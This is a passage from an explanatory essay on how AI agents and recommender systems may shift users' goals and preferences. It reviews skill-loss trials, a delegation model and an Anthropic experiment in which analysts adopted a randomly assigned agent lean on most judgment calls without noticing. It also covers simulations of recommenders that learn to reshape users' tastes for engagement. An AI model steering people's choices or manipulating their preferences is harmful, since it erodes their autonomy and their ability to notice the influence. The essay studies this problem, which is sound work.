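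Nearly everyone wants to avoid overpaying, so this example doesn't change the user's goals. The effect is less clear when the dot helps someone build a website for a side business and then keeps looking for leads as the business grows. That suits a person who wants it to grow, but someone who took up pottery to get away from her job may not have decided whether she wants more customers. With a steady supply of leads, she could end up taking them on without ever deciding.

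According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, a dot with no assigned task does background research in the apps its user has connected, but it can't send messages or change anything in this mode. This restriction guards against unauthorised actions, but the dot can still suggest goals to its user.

A smaller feature comes closer to supplying the goal itself. Since October 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has offered some subscribers a prediction of their next message. After the agent replies, a suggested instruction may appear in the message box, and the user can press Tab to accept it, then edit or send it. The feature is on by default during its test period. The user's message is where she says what she wants, so if she sends the suggested text, a researcher who later reads the conversation may count the instruction as her idea.

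Company executives expect AI to become more proactive. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* reports that Altman expects AI that runs constantly in the background to follow chat and agents. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo gives as a reason that people using chat still have to give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do. These statements describe what the products are for, but they don't show how often users take up suggestions they didn't ask for, or whether the suggestions concern new goals or only better ways to reach old ones.

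### Losing a skill and losing a goal

Most evidence about the effects of relying on AI concerns skill loss, in which people become less able to do something unaided after leaving it to a system. A driver who can't find her way without navigation still decides where to go. People can also gain a skill while pursuing a goal they didn't set. Nadia runs further than she ever has, but the goal came from her agent.

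The two losses could still be connected. Choosing goals takes practice too, and Nadia has had little of it since she handed over her weekends. People also tend to choose goals they think they can achieve, so someone who has come to doubt her abilities may rule out goals she would once have considered.

The most direct evidence on skill comes from the three randomised trials mentioned earlier, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online and gave some of them an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, for a series of problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could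 skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

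In all three of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the AI group solved fewer problems alone than the control group. The gap in the first experiment is probably overstated, because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with the assistant could pass this filter by copying its answers. The filter removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

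The evidence on persistence is weaker, because the difference in skipping in the second experiment was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the average hid the difference, described earlier, between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. But that difference may not be an effect of the AI. The 37 participants who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group, although neither group had help from AI. The unused assistant is unlikely to have caused this gap. More likely, these people were more able or more motivated in ways that the short test beforehand missed, and the same could be true of those who asked only for hints.

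The sessions took about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues review other studies that suggest some loss of skill might last. By their account, Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when working unaided, though a tutoring version partly reduced the harm. Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

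Skipping comes closest to goal-setting, because a person who skips a problem has decided that it isn't worth the effort. But the researchers chose the problems, so someone who gives up on them while earning a fixed fee has not given up a goal of their own, and may just have better things to do. Liu and colleagues go beyond what they measured when they describe their results as evidence for "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence to AI through many small steps.

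One proposed explanation is that people who never work through difficulty alone don't learn what they are capable of. If this is right, it would connect skill to goals, because a person with a poor sense of her own abilities might set herself smaller aims or wait for someone to propose one. The experiments did not test this.

### How reliance and skill can feed on each other

The fourth premise, that repetition makes the next handover easier and taking a goal back harder, describes a self-reinforcing process. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models such a process mathematically for skills. The model tracks how a person's skill θ and the share *p* of tasks she delegates to AI change over time. Her skill runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well she does a kind of task unaided, and *p* is the share of those same tasks. The AI has a fixed skill θₐ on the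 same scale.

Skill changes according to

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets is learning. She improves through the tasks she does herself, and faster when she has more left to learn. The second is decay, which grows with the share she delegates, and Δ sets its strength. Delegation changes according to

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The bracket compares how far her work and the AI's fall short of perfect. She delegates more if hers falls further short and less if the AI's does. The constant κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors outside the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

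If someone always delegated the same share p of her tasks, her skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, if she delegates a fifth of them, she ends up with a skill of 0.67, whatever her starting skill. She gets rusty, but her skill stops falling at that level and would recover if she delegated less.

When delegation responds to performance, the model has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with everything delegated. A boundary separates the starting levels of skill and delegation that lead to each. For example, suppose two people both start with a skill of 0.4 under Huang and Vishnoi's default values (AI skill = 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3). The first delegates 15% of her tasks at the start. She overtakes the AI, delegates less over time and approaches full skill. The second starts by delegating 30%. She improves slightly at first but never catches up with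 the AI, so she delegates more, practises less and eventually loses the skill.

Better AI makes the second outcome more likely. If the AI's skill in this example is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the person who started at 15% also ends up losing the skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, raising the AI's skill can only enlarge the set of starting points that lead to skill loss. A stronger AI can also make the loss harder to notice, because it can take longer for her delegated work to fall behind what she would have managed without it.

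The extreme outcomes depend on simplifying assumptions. If people also learn by studying the AI's output, the lower outcome moves above zero, though a state of low skill and heavy delegation remains. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as an account of the general pattern and did not fit it to data about real people. They suggest testing it by recording how much people delegate and occasionally giving them tasks to do alone. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should move apart.

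The earlier illustration assumed that the pull back towards Nadia's starting priorities weakened. Huang and Vishnoi show how a person's capacity to manage alone could weaken because she responds reasonably to good results, which makes the fourth premise more plausible for tasks. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had help then did worse without it, which supports one link in the loop.

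The model is harder to extend to goals because it assumes an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, who scores all work against a fixed target, and the person delegates more when the AI's work scores better. Nobody scores how Nadia spends her weekends, so she may have less reason to keep handing over more, and the loop could be weaker for goals than for tasks. But she also has nothing to correct her if she overestimates the agent's suggestions. In a variant of the model where people overestimate the AI's skill, more of them end up with low skill and heavy delegation.

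An experiment could adapt Liu and colleagues' design to test whether planning with an agent affects the goals people later set on their own. Participants would plan several weeks of their free time with or without an agent, then plan the next week alone. Researchers would count how many goals each person listed, how many of those the agent had suggested earlier, and how many people listed none.

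## How often people accept an agent's judgment calls

The second premise is that users mostly accept the choices an agent makes for them. The best evidence is the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which analysts sided with their AI agent on 86% of judgment calls. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), experts who hand work to an agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, and the experiment tested that assumption.

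Most earlier research on relying on AI used questions with right answers, so researchers could count how often people accepted a wrong suggestion or rejected a right one. Judgment calls have no right answer, so Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), randomised the agent's opinion and checked whether the analysts' choices followed it.

### How the trial worked

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that farms could choose to pay for. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to more farms or close it, and would extend it only if it raised farm productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board never defined productivity, according to the Chinese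 news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

Each analyst therefore had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to put it above or below the board's threshold. For example, a farm that cut its operating costs by a fifth and harvested a tenth less would look worse on yield per hectare but better on yield per unit of cost.

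A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never distort the data, and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had been assigned positions to favour. The last column of the table gives the share of analysts who sided with the agent on each choice, as reported in Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

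| Choice | One option | The other option | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger farms count for more | 90% |
| Comparison | Track how farms changed after joining, against farms that didn't join | Compare the two groups directly, with statistical adjustments | 82% |
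| Farms covered | Only those that joined | The whole membership | 81% |

The average of 86% overstates how many choices the agent decided, because an analyst who ignored it would still match a coin flip half the time. Suppose the agent's lean settled a share *x* of the choices and the analysts made the rest independently, matching the lean by luck in half of them:

x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.86, so x = 0.72

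Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the same figure directly. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the other, a very large effect for an hour's work. Assuming no analyst chose an option because the agent opposed it, about seven choices in ten would have been different if the coin flip had made the agent favour the other option.

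Analysts who had taken a side before hearing the agent's arguments switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Since 6% is how often they changed their minds anyway, the agent's disagreement accounts for most of the switching.

The agent's lean was random, so it disagreed with an analyst's existing view about half the time. Analysts who already had a view therefore ended up with the agent's option in about 77% of cases (the average of 60% and 94%). The overall figure was 86%, so analysts with no view yet must have followed the agent more often than that. Nadia had never ranked her parents against her savings, which puts her closer to the analysts with no view.

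The choice of productivity measure had the highest figure, 92%, and was also the closest to goal-setting, because it meant deciding what the board's request meant and what would count as success. But the difference between 92% and 81% is only about five or six analysts, so the ranking of the four choices could be due to chance.

### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's lean had much less effect on the recommendation to the board. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended it, against 36% when it favoured the opposite. If the coin split the fifty analysts about evenly, that gap is four or five people.

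Herdağdelen and colleagues' main estimate of this effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect. TecnoAndroid notes that the p-value was 0.037, below the usual threshold of 0.05, before adjusting for the analysts' characteristics, but that both tests are one-sided, which means they count only results in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both values, putting them above the threshold. The result suggests that the lean influenced the recommendation but doesn't establish it. The same is true of another estimate, that the lean made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy at odds with their own numbers (p = 0.110).

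The effect was probably weaker because by the end the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for the agent's opinion to matter. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation using only the agent's leans on those choices. Among analysts who recommended either extending the service or closing it, these predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The analysts judged for themselves whether the estimate met the threshold, but the agent had already influenced the estimate.

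A fixed outside standard seems to limit an agent's influence, but people rarely have one for their own lives. Nobody has told Nadia, for example, how much a good weekend must improve her health. A person can also make the final decision independently and still reach the outcome that the agent's earlier choices favored.

### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In a survey, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

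The 15% is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it looks. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason, not the history of how she came by it, much as someone explaining a theorem doesn't usually name the teacher who taught it. The ownership ratings are more troubling. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced the people who called the recommendation their own about as much as those who gave it more of the credit. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, adds that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others. Neither a sense of ownership nor confidence seems to tell a person how far an agent has steered her. (Whether a choice that a coin could have reversed can still be hers is a separate question.)

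A similar pattern appeared long before AI agents, in an experiment described in a commentary in The Transmitter. Researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to estate agents and undergraduates. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted it, but the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgment. Expertise may help people explain a judgment without helping them notice what caused it.

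### Limits of the trial

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leans to measure their effect, so an ordinary agent may argue less consistently for one side. But ordinary assistants do lean. *Directional AI Advice*, a field experiment at a Chinese hospital, gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. In the conversation logs, the chatbot routinely cautioned against taking medication. That lean was not randomly assigned, so it would push many patients in the same direction.

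The sample may also have favoured the agent. The researchers recruited 61 analysts, but the fifty exclude the 11 who chose to work without AI, so all of them were already willing to use it. They also had nothing at stake because the cooperative was fictional, and they might have argued harder over a decision that affected them.

The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). That seems unlikely to have produced the 72-point effect, but it matters more for the borderline result on the recommendation. Anthropic makes the agent, and its staff designed the task, wrote the hidden instructions and analysed the data. The result does not flatter the company, but a replication by outsiders with another company's agent would make it more convincing.

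The trial had a single session and no follow-up, so it can't show whether the analysts would choose the same way a month later without the agent, which is the kind of lasting change the third premise requires. Both options were also always defensible, so accepting the agent's choice never made the analysts less accurate, and the 86% figure doesn't measure how often they would have accepted bad advice.

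The 50 people who used the agent may have done better work because of it. Their median time was 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the 11 who worked alone, and only 3 of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11. Those who worked alone had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. Still, an analyst could reasonably keep using the agent based on these results.

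### Persuasion or deference

The 86% figure alone doesn't distinguish good judgment from deference, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants "were persuaded or went along". An analyst who was persuaded would drop an option if the reasons for it no longer held up, while one who deferred would keep it for as long as the agent favoured it.

The trial contains some evidence that the agents persuaded the analysts. The agents argued honestly, and most analysts could repeat the arguments afterwards, which might have been difficult for someone who had merely clicked "accept". Rejecting the agent's choice also took little effort, since the agent could have written the code for either option. Saving effort is therefore a less likely motive here than it was among people who typed "answer?" to get through a set of fractions.

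But the analysts could have repeated an argument without weighing it. They also mostly heard one side, so even careful reasoning could have led them to whichever option the agent favoured. In the earlier model of small influences, a user's priority ends up the same whether she moves towards a suggestion out of respect for the argument or respect for the agent.

What would help depends on why analysts accept the agent's judgment calls. If one-sided persuasion explains the 86%, presenting the case for both options should bring the figure down towards 50%. If analysts defer, they will still ask which option the agent prefers and take it. In either case, having an opinion first would protect people only partly, since analysts who had already taken a side still switched in most cases where the agent disagreed.

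Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one part of the trial at a time:

| Change to the trial | If analysts were persuaded | If analysts deferred |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states its preference but gives no reasons | They follow it much less often | They follow it about as often |
| The agent gives deliberately weak reasons | They follow it much less often | They follow it about as often |
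| The same argument appears in an unsigned note | It sways them about as much | It sways them less |
| The agent argues both sides equally well, then names its preference | Their choices split about evenly | They follow the stated preference |
| The same choice comes up a month later with no agent | They choose the same way and can answer objections | They go back to their old habits, or guess |

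Some experiments come close to the second row. TecnoAndroid describes five by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which a total of 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Those who saw an AI suggestion, which was always wrong, said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

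Reasonable persuasion can't easily explain that. But the questions were hard enough that many participants probably had no way to test a suggestion, while the analysts had professional knowledge and the data in front of them. A person choosing goals for her own life is somewhere in between. Nadia knows better than any agent whether she enjoyed last Saturday, but she can't check whether she would have been happier joining a choir than taking up running.

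Personal decisions also involve values, and people can agree with an adviser's decision but not its reasons, or with its reasons but not its decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied the two kinds of agreement separately in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed each person three AI advisers responding to everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that fit the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

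In one illustration, someone who puts family first is offered a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. The last adviser would tell her to accept it, arguing that the extra money is how she will care for them in the long run.

When asked which adviser they would consult about a dilemma, people chose the last one most often, in 40% of cases. They may have wanted to hear the other side from someone who understood them, which is a good reason to ask for advice. Park and colleagues did not test whether the advice changed anyone's decision, but the finding suggests that people may prefer to consult an adviser that starts from their values and leads them to a different conclusion. Nadia's agent similarly cited her Sunday runs when it proposed the race.

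### What people say they want to keep

Most people don't say they are willing to leave 86% of their judgment calls to software. Wheeler and colleagues found that respondents often wanted to keep the final say and were less willing to automate tasks in professional settings than in travel or communication. They cite an earlier audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 American professions, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

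People seem to become more cautious as an AI system gets closer to acting for them. When participants in Park and colleagues' study considered using the advisers on new tasks, they chose none of them 12% of the time if the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and real convenience might weaken this reluctance, but it matches that of the students described earlier who wanted to confirm anything irreversible.

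The analysts in the Anthropic trial had everything these respondents asked for. They were involved throughout and made each choice, and the recommendation went out in their names. But the influence came as advice, and having the final say did little to guard against it.

Records of who decided what could fail to show the agent's influence for the same reason. An analysis by Anthropic of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. That is reassuring about who is nominally in charge, but a log could list a decision as the user's when it began with the agent, as with Codex's suggested messages. An analyst's "yes, let's use yield per hectare" could be recorded this way.

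When Wiesenfeld and Nov gave people scenarios about health and financial advice, participants rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They wanted both information and a recommendation from human experts, but only information from AI. An agent that followed this preference would have presented both measures of productivity without recommending one. People might find such an agent tiresome in practice, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. Using AI may make people less cautious, or people who like automation may just be the first to try it.

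### Help that arrives before anyone asks

The analysts began the conversation themselves, but with proactive help, the system also chooses the moment. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) studied how much the timing matters. In the study, 32 people answered factual questions in an online survey while sensors recorded their mouse movements and small changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, which reflect arousal. A program learned each person's usual pattern and offered an AI explanation when it detected signs of difficulty. For comparison, the same people also got help at random moments and at deliberately wrong ones.

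Well-timed help raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%, and the system failed to offer help in 23% of the cases where people needed it, down from 51%. People also accepted well-timed offers more often than other offers, which suggests that users don't simply take whatever software gives them. Proactive offers can also help people who would never have asked. In earlier surveys, often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations.

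The participants also rated the well-timed system as more benevolent, which makes sense for a survey of factual questions about turbochargers and protein. People who hesitate over a judgment call often have no settled view, and the analysts without a view followed the agent most. An agent that learned to speak up whenever Nadia hesitated could be most helpful and most influential at the same time.

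Proactive help might also change what people do before it arrives. Someone who learns that an explanation appears when she stalls could start waiting for one instead of trying her own idea. That would resemble the delegation drift described earlier, except that she would no longer need to ask. Researchers could look for this by tracking over several weeks how long people pause before their first attempt, then switching the help off without warning to see whether they still pause.

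## What preference drift is and why it is hard to detect

Preference drift is a lasting change in what a person wants that comes from using a system and that nobody chose. It happens, for example, when a music app changes people's taste as a side effect of trying to keep them listening. Taking a course to learn to like jazz doesn't count, because the person chose the change, and neither does an advertiser making people want a car, because the advertiser chose it for them.

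The premise that accepted choices change what people want next depends largely on preference drift. But companies' evidence is usually a log of what users chose, which can look the same whether or not their preferences have changed.

### Five explanations for one log

Suppose that jazz makes up one in ten of the songs that Ines, an invented listener, plays. Her music app recommends more of it for a month, and by the end jazz makes up four in ten. The log would show the same rise in each of these cases:

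| What changed | What happened to Ines | Extra observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The options shown | The home page now leads with jazz, and she plays whatever is near the top | Bring back the old home page. She returns to one song in ten at once |
| Her beliefs about the options | She likes to work to music without words, and has learned that a lot of jazz has none | Offer her other music without words. She takes it just as readily |
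| Her knowledge of her own taste | She had never heard any Ethiopian jazz and loved the first track | Look up her first rating. It was high from the start and hasn't risen |
| Her mood | She has had a bad month and wants slow music | Ask again in a few weeks. She has stopped playing jazz, though the app still recommends it |
| What she wants (preference drift) | She found jazz dull at first and came to like it by hearing it often | Stop the recommendations, bring back the old home page and wait three months. She still picks jazz, and her early ratings were low |

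People's choices can change because of new beliefs rather than new preferences, which is easy to overlook. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models recommendations purely as information about how much a user would value each item, and compares what people consume with and without that information. In a model like this, people can change what they consume while their preferences stay the same.

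None of these observations shows that the app was responsible. Ines might have a friend who started a band, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences also shift with age, hunger and scarcity. To rule out other causes, researchers would have to withhold the extra jazz from a random group of listeners and compare them with the rest.

Ines may also be playing jazz to influence what the app recommends later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested for this in a laboratory by changing what participants believed about the algorithm and about how long they would use it. Neither belief should affect the choices of people who simply pick what they like. The paper concludes that users do adapt their choices to shape what they see later, so even an accurate log of those choices partly reflects attempts to influence the system.

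Discovery and drift are the hardest pair to separate, because both last and they differ only in the early ratings. Ines can't rate jazz before she hears some, and hearing it may already change her taste. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows this problem in a mathematical model where people move towards content they already lean towards and reject the rest. Each recommendation that helps the system learn a user's preferences also shifts those preferences. A recommender in this model can do nearly as well as possible by finding out which side a user leans to and then repeatedly recommending any one item from that side. Its users would seem well served, and its results would give no sign that it was changing their preferences.

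Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form their preferences only when someone asks. Their answers depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and more people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate. Asking Ines every week how much she likes jazz might help her decide that she likes it.

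It also matters which preferences have changed. Kanwal and Tran divide them into short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments that are part of a person's identity, and general values. A log of songs mostly records short-term wants. Ines might play more jazz without coming to think of herself as a jazz lover, whereas Nadia came to think of herself as a runner after her Sunday runs.

Kanwal and Tran also describe psychological research in which people valued an option more after choosing it. This happened most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain, as Nadia's priorities were.

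### Psychological models of changing taste

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into equations. It represents a person's taste as a list of numbers, π, and each item, such as a song, as another list, v. The better the two lists match, the higher the person rates the item. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how fast the person's taste moves with each recommendation.

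Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In a 1968 experiment at Oregon State University, a person completely covered by a black bag joined a course, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. In an experiment with pictures of made-up products, each extra showing raised people's ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain fell to 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The equation moves taste a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system recommends:

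change in π = γ(v − π)

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of pleasure to fade until people return to their usual level. In one study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Here taste moves towards a fixed baseline π₀, whatever the system recommends:

change in π = γ(π₀ − π)

The earlier illustration of how small suggestions add up combined these two equations.

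Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what turns out well and avoid what turns out badly. Curmei and colleagues compare how much a person likes an item with a weighted average of how much she liked earlier ones, and call the difference surprise, S. Her taste moves towards the item after a good surprise and towards its opposite after a bad one:

change in π = γ|S|(v − π) if S is positive, and γ|S|(−v − π) if S is negative

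In simulations of mere exposure, users who kept getting the same item developed a taste that matched it. In simulations of operant conditioning, a user liked an item more and more until her expectations caught up. A slight disappointment then moved her towards indifference, until a new enthusiasm began. Curmei and colleagues knew of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggested looking for them in data from real recommenders.

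These patterns affect how long a study must run. Suppose Ines hears one jazz track a day and γ is 0.1 for mere exposure and 0.01 for hedonic adaptation, as in their simulations. Mere exposure alone would move her preference 96% of the way to jazz in 30 days. If the jazz then stopped and only adaptation acted on her, about three-quarters of the change would remain a month later, and half would remain after 69 days. A researcher who checked after a month could easily mistake a slow return for a lasting change.

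A company's usual measures might not reveal preference drift either. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that offered only items in the direction the user's taste was already moving. It beat the standard method on both engagement and the diversity of what users consumed, because it kept shifting their tastes. Someone watching those two measures would think the product had improved.

They did not fit the equations to data from real recommenders, and they say they chose these forms partly for simplicity. The equations are best used as descriptions of what to look for.

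### Estimating drift before it happens

A recommender can have a reason to change tastes even if no engineer wants it to. If jazz fans are more predictable than people with mixed tastes, a system that learns to maximise listening over many weeks will do better by turning Ines into a jazz fan. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to find this out before a company releases a system, and to discourage it:

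1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and what they picked. The model estimates each user's current preferences, then predicts her next choice by assuming that people more often pick what they like more.
2. Simulate the new recommender. It shows a list, the simulated user picks something, and the model updates its estimate of her preferences. Repeating this gives a forecast of how her taste would evolve.
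3. Choose a baseline, meaning a course of change that seems acceptable.
4. Take the items she picked under the new recommender and work out how much she would have valued them with the baseline preferences. A large gap is a warning.
5. Train the recommender again, this time rewarding it for items that she would value under the baseline as well as under her current preferences.

They used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and what her preferences would have become with a recommender that picked items at random. They treated the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender.

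Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Most users began near 130 degrees. They made users more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so that a system could gain by moving them there. The table gives the total value of what users picked, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. "Short-term" systems optimize only for the next choice, and "long-term" systems plan ahead.

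| System | Valued by the preferences it induced | Valued by initial preferences | Valued by preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty scored highest by the preferences it had produced. By users' initial preferences, their choices scored slightly below zero. With the penalty, the score by initial preferences rose to 6.21 and the score by induced preferences fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which might matter to a company that depends on engagement.

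These users were simulated, so the −0.08 doesn't measure any real app's effect on people. Carroll and colleagues designed the test so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they trained the penalised system on the same three scores they later used to judge it. The experiment shows that the penalty can work when users follow the researchers' rules. Under those rules, users drift towards more "convenient" tastes. Curmei and colleagues object that the rules come from an economic theory whose relevance to recommenders Carroll and colleagues never discuss.

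The scores in the table also rely on perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues used the model trained on logs to evaluate the same long-term system without a penalty, its score by initial preferences was 1.28 instead of −0.08. The ranking of the systems stayed the same, but the estimate understated the drift.

More fundamentally, different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, so it may be impossible to tell from logs which preferences a person has, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Their assumptions were good enough to recover the simulated users' tastes, but nobody could check whether they hold for real people. The method also treats a preference as whatever explains a person's behaviour at that moment, so it can't tell the month when Ines felt low from a lasting change in her preferences.

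### Choosing what counts as acceptable change

If initial preferences are the baseline, every change counts as suspect, including discovering a favourite album. Carroll and colleagues combine this baseline with another because they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system that holds users to their past preferences will fit them less and less as the world around them changes.

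The random recommender lets preferences change but isn't neutral. It shows items in proportion to what the catalogue contains, so if two-thirds of the songs are pop, it will mostly play pop. Carroll and colleagues describe a better baseline, which is how people's preferences would change if they could see all the available content and think it through. However, nobody can collect data from such people.

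Baselines are harder to define for agents. Nadia's initial preferences would be her priorities in the first March, but she had never ranked them. Comparing her agent with one that planned random weekends wouldn't work, because she would stop using the random one. The natural comparison is a year without an agent. Nobody can observe that year for Nadia, but researchers could estimate the average difference by giving agents to some people and not to others.

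### When earlier and later selves disagree

Even a perfect record of someone's changing preferences would not settle which ones an AI system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded it for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well, she would end up content, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

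Researchers usually describe such systems with a Markov decision process, a model in which a system takes actions, the actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, including through the AI's actions. Which function applies depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions, and anything else that affects her evaluations. By their definition, an AI influences a person if her reward functions evolve differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

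In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. Over more than two rounds the total is positive, so a system that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at the time will always convert him.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a flaw in each:

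| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence that leaves her content pays |
| The person at the start | The AI holds her to wishes she may have outgrown |
| The selves she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on the course she was already on, and may still influence her badly |
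| The person at each moment, with a ban on influence | Often the only thing left for the AI to do is nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for later | Clickbait still pays, because its cost in trust comes afterwards |
| One "correct" self | Somebody has to decide which self that is |
| All her possible selves, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the AI | Her selves may agree on nothing except inaction |

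Judging an AI's influence by the preferences a person had at the start can fail badly as a protection against drift. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet and an AI could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. Judged by his original ambition, the AI should keep him writing poetry however unhappy he becomes. By the same standard, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it should keep him one.

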